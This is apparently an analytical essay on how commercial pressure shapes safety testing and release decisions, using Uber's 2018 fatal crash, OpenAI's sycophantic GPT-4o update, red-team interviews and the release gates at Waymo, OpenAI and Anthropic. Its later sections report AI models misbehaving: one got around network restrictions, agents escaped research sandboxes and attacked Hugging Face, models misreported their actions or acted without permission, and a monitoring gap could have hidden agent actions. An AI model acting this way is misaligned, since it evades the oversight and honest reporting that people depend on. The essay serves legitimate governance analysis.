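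Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

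If this is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them reduces safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. With an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
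|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, how careful the leader is depends on its lead over the second team, and a leader far enough ahead can take full precautions and still win. More teams can make the race safer when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win against many rivals. With a *μ* of 10, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

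A product launch resembles this race in that testing takes time a company could use to get ahead, and rivals can see each other's launches and published scores, so they often know when the race is close. But the model has one race and one winner, whereas several AI companies can sell similar products for years. A disaster in the model is also equally bad for every team. In a market, much of the harm falls on customers and bystanders, which makes skimping on testing more tempting. However, a company that has an accident may lose customers to a rival that waited, which makes skimping less tempting. The model helps explain why close competition can reduce testing, but its percentages don't apply to Waymo or OpenAI.

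Being first may also be worth less than companies think. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and its regulations. They cite research arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If so, a company loses little by testing for longer. They also note that AI development may be a continuing race to stay ahead, with no finish line.

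### When safety pays

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from getting to market sooner. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the release-time rule, making a company pay for more of the harm raises its *c*₂ from 5 back to 10 and lengthens testing from 6 days to 22.

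Markets reward safety when a company and its customers both know how safe the product is and the customers will pay for a safer one. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years also has a reason to protect its reputation. Liability and regulation are meant to give companies an incentive to make products safe when customers lack information or the harm falls on someone else.

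Askell and colleagues think all of these incentives are weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a complex model, and even its developer may be unable to measure the risk. The person injured may be a pedestrian who never bought the product. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, and companies can move to another country to avoid regulation. If AI improves quickly enough, courts and regulators may be too slow to have much effect.

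This creates a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that they all test properly but each gains by testing less. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot if they all cooperate, and lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a company that keeps its word loses little when a rival breaks theirs, and if the rival gains little by doing so. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this and note that staff at technology companies care about the effects of what they build.

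### Liability for AI products

The legal incentives have become stronger since that paper, particularly in Europe. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software and AI systems as products, including cloud-based ones, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

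Several of the rules are directly relevant to testing after release. A company can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after release if the defect came from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update. Its liability also doesn't shrink if a hacker exploited the weakness. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. This applies to both the taxi and the assistant.

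Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if it refuses. Test records would be an obvious request. A company might worry that a record of known faults will be used against it, but having no test records could hurt it more.

The directive leaves large gaps for AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, but not for money they lose. If an agent sends a resignation letter and the user loses a salary, the directive probably won't help. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that the directive does cover medically recognised psychological harm, which may matter more for chatbots, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use exclusively for work.

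National laws are also at different stages. Germany had made significant progress by late October, while Spain was still at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft law. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years.

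A separate AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn by the EU, might have filled some of the gaps. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate, including over who is responsible for harm during testing. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back.

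Italy has gone further on its own with Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September. People harmed by an AI system can now obtain evidence, rely on a presumption that the system caused the harm, and claim directly from the company's liability insurer (Mondaq, *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*). In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed strict liability for software and AI, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

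Lawsuits also take time, which weakens their effect on a release decision. Suppose the company in the worked example pays for late faults five years after release and can earn 10% a year on its money. A cost of 10 is then worth about 6.2 today, and the best testing time falls from 22 days to 11.

### Insurance

Insurers can bring some of that future cost forward by charging higher premiums to companies that test badly. They often use simulation tests to estimate how likely an AI system is to make errors before agreeing to cover it, and Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* describes this as a "de facto audit". But if the premium is the same however much a company tests, insurance weakens its incentive to test, because someone else pays for the faults.

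The insurance available is small compared with the potential liabilities of the biggest AI developers, which insurers that specialise in AI put at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re, a reinsurer, offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, which is half a percent of $10 billion. The specialist insurers may overstate the liabilities because they sell insurance, and their figures are not based on court judgments. But even if the estimates are ten times too high, the Munich Re policy would cover only a small part of the loss.

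Ordinary insurance policies are also becoming less useful. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, published clauses that exclude injuries and damage caused by generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that many leading insurers have filed to adopt them. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim's cyber policy may well pay out. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that the operator of the agents is less likely to be covered, because its cyber policy may not cover attacks on others and its professional errors policy generally requires a wrongful act by the company.

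The lack of insurance cover gives a rich company more reason to test, since it would have to pay for any damage itself. A start-up with few assets has much less to lose, because it can go bankrupt.

### Recalls, permits and customers

Recalls are a weaker deterrent for software than for ordinary cars. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault, which a software update can't fix. Waymo can fix many faults with an update, so suspending service in the meantime is likely to cost it more than the repair.

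Losing a permit is much more serious. California's freeway ban stops Waymo from selling one kind of trip until it can show that its corrections work. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, closed after losing its permits in the state. A regulator can impose such a ban within days, so it affects a company's income much sooner than most lawsuits do. OpenAI needs no comparable permit to release a new version of its assistant, so it depends more on its customers' opinion.

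Customers can reward careful testing only if they can recognise it. A bank choosing an AI agent for its staff can ask for attack success rates and run its own tests, and it may pay more for a product that does well. But someone ordering a driverless taxi can't compare this week's software with last week's. Even for the bank, one company's attack success rate is hard to compare with another's, so a seller that spends an extra month on testing may have trouble proving that its product is safer.

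## How schedule pressure has changed testing inside companies

A company may save money by testing less, but that doesn't prove it tests less. Outsiders rarely see a test schedule, so most of the evidence comes from a handful of cases, and some sources are much better than others. Accident investigators can study a company's records and have no commercial interest in the findings. A company that admits a mistake is probably telling the truth about it, but it decides what to leave out. Researchers who interview employees can ask them all the same questions but usually can't verify the answers. Unnamed insiders who talk to journalists often know the most about deadlines, but some may have a grudge, and readers can't tell which ones do.

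### What investigators found at Uber

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Uber was still developing the software, so the testing itself put the public at risk.

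The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Software's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
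| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed it was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still or continue along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted the same |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency but held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

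Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision after the pause, the car would slow down only gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

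The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it could have stopped from 43 miles per hour in about 21 metres. It was about 22 metres from her when the software recognised the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The board also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, but managers rarely checked the videos from inside the cars.

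In autumn 2017, Uber also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The company told investigators that this let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the second person's job simple enough for the driver to do as well. The self-driving unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road tests.

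A fairly simple track test could have exposed the danger. Uber's operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company used motorised dummies to train them for this situation, which its software could not handle. After the crash, the British organisation Thatcham Research restaged it on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model, with its emergency braking on, either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

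None of this shows that a deadline caused the crash. The NTSB's chairman said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), but the board did not mention a deadline in its findings or its statement of probable cause.

### What Uber's insiders said about deadlines

The deadlines come from press reports. In 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven unnamed current and former employees of the unit and saw internal emails and meeting notes. The employees said the unit's leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would shut it down. The leaders planned to take him on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and hold a large public demonstration at the end of the year.

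A separate Business Insider article, relaying a New York Times report, also mentions the April ride and adds that the cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo had reported over 5,500 miles between interventions in California the year before. The companies tested in different places, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large helps explain why managers were nervous.

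In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for the year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers said in an email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They later restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking. One employee pointed out that a car with gentler reactions would also give a smoother ride.

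The timing is suspicious, but the email gave safety as the reason. The engineers argued that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers and that the operator would deal with real emergencies. Uber later told the NTSB something similar about false alarms. Official records partly support the engineers, because 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode were rear-end crashes. However, people also run into the back of cars that are driving normally. The engineers may have believed they were making the tests safer, but relying on the operator made little sense just after Uber had removed the second operator.

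The claim that Uber wanted more miles is better supported. Insiders told Business Insider that putting one operator in each car let the unit cover more miles without hiring twice as many people, which fits Uber's explanation to the NTSB. The company also admitted in a safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers reward miles without human intervention, an operator has a reason not to take over when the car does something dangerous.

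Some employees also said that bonuses rewarded people for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them. One engineer who worked closely with the unit's head thought the main problem was poor communication rather than the deadlines, with teams unaware that others had disabled a feature or that it had failed on the track.

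*Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reports that Robbie Miller emailed Uber's top management before the crash (which was in March) to say that the cars were having frequent accidents. The email was later leaked. Smart Cities Dive reports that he recommended better training and more than one operator per car. He also thought Uber could cut its test fleet by as much as 85% and still collect the safety data it needed. If he was right, most of the test driving put the public at risk while adding little useful safety data.

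Uber stopped road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, with two people in each car, Volvo's emergency braking switched on and the one-second pause removed. At the time of the NTSB's report, it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles per hour. The Eno Center for Transportation (2018) reports that Uber also published a safety self-assessment and a law firm's review of its safety culture. The unit ended up doing far less road testing than it would have under a slower programme.

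### An OpenAI update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After the update, ChatGPT flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

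The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks:

1. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.
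2. Experienced staff tried the model by hand. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
3. A small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. They seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy about an update that had scored well. OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

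The A/B test was particularly poor at detecting sycophancy. It used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and the company had just trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore probably score well. Showing the update to more users would have made the result more precise but no more useful for detecting sycophancy.

Red teaming might have helped, but OpenAI says it does this for its most advanced models and for risky new features, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. Its required safety tests focused mainly on malicious users, but the people at risk here were ordinary users asking for advice.

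The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. The company therefore did most of its monitoring after every user had the update. Limiting it to a small share of users over the weekend would have had little downside.

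OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and user ratings are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These are sensible changes, but the account cannot show whether OpenAI made them.

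OpenAI does not mention a deadline. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which suggests a fast routine but not necessarily a rushed one. The better-documented commercial pressure in this case is that the company had data showing customers liked the product and only a vague feeling that something was wrong. Another week would have helped only if someone had used it to find out what was bothering the testers.

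### From six months to a few days

Two weeks before that update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. A current tester called the change "reckless".

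The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names o3 as the model that testers had only days to evaluate. Its summary says OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. These articles all repeat the same newspaper report, so they add no evidence beyond it. However, a complaint from eight people is harder to dismiss than a complaint from one, and Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, made a similar one under his own name. According to Windows Central, he said after leaving in 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

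OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster, which is a reasonable explanation for part of the reduction. Software can repeat overnight a fixed set of attacks that would take people weeks. A large team can also do a lot in a short time. The testers who later worked on GPT-5, for example, averaged only about 12 hours each.

Some testing work is hard to speed up. Testers need time to learn how a new model behaves and to follow up on odd results. If they find a serious fault, developers have to fix it and testers have to check the fix. Six months of testing may have been longer than necessary for GPT-4, but a few days leaves very little time to act on unexpected results.

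The number of days alone is a poor measure of a test. The hours of work, the number of attempts and the time left for repairs would be more informative. Anthropic published the hours of work and the number of attempts for Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1.

Other evidence from 2026 does not show a clear trend. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 before the model's bug bounty was ready, but OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. The pause shows that OpenAI will accept a delay after a serious incident. It is not evidence that the company's testers now get more time before a release.

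### Red teams that arrive last

Eleven of the 17 people Ren and colleagues interviewed in China described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. Fixing a serious problem found that late is expensive and may delay the release, which puts pressure on the testers.

One interviewee, who worked for a firm that tests other companies' products, said the pressure had been building from the start. On the fifth day, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later. A red team that loses on purpose is worse than no red team, because the company can present the result as evidence that its product is secure.

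Another tester worked on weather-prediction software. His team produced fake reports of weather disasters, and managers first thought the reports might help promote the product on social media. The testers then got into the system through a back door and paused its weather sensors. The managers were furious and ordered them to stop. The flaw was in the basic design, and the defenders could not fix it.

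The release-time rule would predict roughly this. If a company starts red teaming after finishing the design, fixing a design flaw may cost almost as much before release as after, so the company has little financial reason to look for one.

Managers can also narrow testing without stopping it. One interviewee checked the comments that an AI system wrote under posts on a large social media platform. His team of four divided up a list of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond it. Another interviewee had a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. A test like that is quick and easy to score, but it would miss dangerous medical advice that contained none of the listed terms.

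The same interviewee's manager told testers to use their imagination rather than try published attacks, because the engineers would already have fixed those. This is bad advice for a product that changes regularly, because the manager was assuming that earlier fixes still worked, which is what regression tests are meant to check.

An engineer at an online shopping company said her company would not be the least compliant on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She thought regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers. If every company reasoned this way, each would need to be only slightly better than the worst one, and standards could stay very low without any company openly departing from the norm.

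The red teams were also often small or junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Testers in that position would struggle to insist on a delay even if no manager had hinted that they shouldn't.

These accounts are more detailed than the newspaper reports, but the sample is small. The researchers recruited people through social networks and then through referrals, so the interviewees may know one another or share the same complaints. Several were university researchers rather than company employees. The paper does not name the companies or give their side, and the keyword lists partly reflect Chinese rules on online content. Managers elsewhere may apply pressure differently. The interviews also show a general resistance to costly findings, and deadlines are only one reason for it.

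### Signs that an observer can check

It is hard to prove that a deadline weakened a test, but someone with the right documents can check for several signs of it. Outsiders can sometimes do this from published reports, while staff and regulators may have access to the original plans.

The version in a test report may differ from the version on sale, so the first step is to compare them. *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, Borgmann's personal-website summary of the Financial Times report, says that OpenAI often tested earlier versions instead of final models. The summary is weak evidence about OpenAI, but the practice would matter at any company. Early tests are still useful if the company repeats the important ones on the release candidate.

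The list of tests may have become shorter between the plan and the final report. If the plan for a browser assistant includes email, calendars and payments, but the report covers only email and calendars, an observer should ask why payments are missing. The company may have removed the feature, which would be a good reason. If customers can still use it, the company has released a feature without the testing it had planned.

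Companies can also loosen the pass mark after seeing the results. For example, a company might set a ceiling of 0.5% on the attack success rate, measure 0.8%, and then raise the ceiling to 1%. If it finds that its grader was counting harmless answers as failures, it should correct the 0.8% rather than raise the ceiling. Dated copies of the acceptance criteria make such changes easy to check, so a company that cannot produce them deserves some suspicion.

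A fourth sign is a growing list of known faults that the company has accepted without fixing. Some, such as prompt injection, are unavoidable, but the company can still limit the damage they do. An entry marked only "risk accepted", with no such limit, reason or review date, suggests that somebody wanted to close the issue before launch. Doubts that never reach the list are harder to spot. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o but no specific finding, so an observer should also read testers' comments.

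An observer can check whether the company set its launch date before the test results came in. In September 2018, when Uber's self-driving unit did not yet have permission to return to the road, its leaders heard at a meeting that they had to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to documents that Business Insider saw. Setting a date early is normal, because advertising and customer support need preparation. It becomes worrying if the company has always launched on the planned date, even when testers reported serious faults a few days before.

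## Deciding whether to release, and who can say no

Testers can find a serious fault and still lose the argument over the launch date. The outcome depends largely on the release gate, especially who makes the decision and who can overrule it.

### Waymo's readiness review

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo decides whether a release candidate is ready for the road. All nine work at Waymo, so this is the company's description of itself. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the review takes place before safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas and the introduction of new vehicles. It uses twelve acceptance criteria:

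| Criterion | What Waymo looks at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, with the likelihood and worst plausible harm of each |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement, and how risky any gaps are |
| Collision avoidance testing | Results against a reference driver in emergencies that other people start |
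| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car wrongly stops, slows down or gets stranded |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and expected rates of traffic violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Overall behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of situations that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
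| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each relevant bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff monitoring the service catch new dangers and act on them, if necessary by suspending it |

Some of these criteria concern the company's work rather than the car's driving, so an unfinished hazard analysis can count against a release candidate that drives well.

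Senior staff at Waymo weigh the twelve results together rather than combining them into one score, because the company has no sound way to put a risk of hacking and a risk of hitting a cyclist on the same scale. No criterion outranks the others, and missing a single target seldom blocks a release by itself. But Favarò and colleagues mention in a footnote that one event can be enough to block a release, and that this has happened.

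Waymo has a good reason to avoid a single score, because fewer collisions could offset a new tendency to pass stopped school buses. But relying on judgement lets people who want to launch explain away a bad result.

Each testing method has an owner, an expert who recommends targets and reports how the release candidate did. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the proposed targets and, after the tests, drafts a recommendation on whether to approve the release. The Safety Board has the final say on both the targets and the release. A separate team writes the safety case, which is meant to check that the whole process is sound.

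The Safety Board can also approve a release with limits. It can leave dense fog out of the operational design domain, cap the fleet's mileage, send fewer cars to cities where it is less certain of the results, or slow the rollout. These options probably make it easier to resist schedule pressure, because the board can hold back the risky part of a release without blocking the rest.

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation, but the paper contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. That is a reasonable argument against imposing a common standard now, but it isn't a reason for Waymo to withhold the numbers it already uses.

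Some of Waymo's corrections have not worked. Its taxis entered another freeway closure in November 2026, after a recall meant to keep them out. The target for such errors may have been too lenient, or the cars may have driven worse than the tests predicted. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the targets.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Waymo's review covers everything from fatal crashes to blocked intersections, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks AI abilities in three areas that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. An assistant that sends an unwanted resignation letter falls far below that level, as did the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so OpenAI has to catch such failures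 with its other launch checks.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if, for example, it can carry out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too.

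A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for their recommendation. A committee of the board of directors oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

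OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes dangerous abilities in some detail, but it only requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That standard is vague enough to be easy to meet when a launch is due. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions prevent a sudden collapse in standards, but they might allow a gradual decline, because a company can stay slightly safer than its worst competitor while both become less safe.

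### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

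The company reasons that it would lose its influence on safety if it fell behind. After AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support, since a careful team with a close rival may lose to a more reckless one.

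One objection to the new rule is that it applies only when Anthropic would lose little by pausing. The leading AI companies are often close together, so Anthropic might never have to pause under it. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, lists the change alongside Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals and its heavy spending on automating AI research. He also points out that Anthropic has a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on models that only its own staff use.

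Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, including delaying its Mythos model. Thezvi agrees about the losses but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes sacrifices money or goodwill for safety. But it can't replace a pledge, because rivals can't rely on Anthropic to make the same choice next time and so have less reason to slow down themselves.

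Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build an internal red-teaming method for its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that would find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic claims to have met a date, but Anthropic assessed the result itself, and the goal did not require it to delay any release until the method was ready.

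The company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reasons to revise thresholds as it learns more, but they are a weak constraint if it can revise them without anyone else's approval.

### When developers did delay

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 because its agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before and its tests of Astra, then an upcoming model, showed large advances in hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, states that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It was therefore pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

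OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The extra monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

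Read strictly, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls, and by early September it had released GPT-6 Astra and rated it Critical. That is consistent with the framework if the new controls met that standard, but OpenAI itself judged whether they did.

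A second pause came after a research model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

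During that pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI might have missed these flaws without the pause, and it fixed them before it resumed training on 1 October.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The pause came in the same summer that its models breached three outside organisations during tests.

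These pauses all affected training or internal research. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a release gate because test results stopped a product that OpenAI had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and reported its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

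The fault arose partly because OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and a more persistent model is also more likely to exceed its instructions. Many customers would have liked the persistence, just as many users had liked GPT-4o's flattery, but this time the company held the model back.

Internal tests and the researchers' concerns seem to have been enough to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, since the September incident involved a different model. But OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both called for slower development that month. A delay is less risky when the main rival has endorsed slowing down, and a harmful release would have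 been especially embarrassing at that time. It is hard to say whether the same test results would have stopped the model a year earlier.

### What has happened since October

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while the two companies were competing fiercely for business customers.

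The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the new model's system card. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The new model may still report its work much better than GPT-6.1 did, but without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether it improved enough or OpenAI lowered its standard.

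GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring. But testing did change this release. OpenAI found that the new models had become easier to trick into giving forbidden help, and it adjusted which requests they refuse.

The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a stricter process. A model must now pass one safety review before staff can use it for practical work and another before outsiders can use it. The company has also introduced safety cases, and it acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, which suggests its involvement is not automatic.

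Outside checks have lagged behind OpenAI's own. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring software. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

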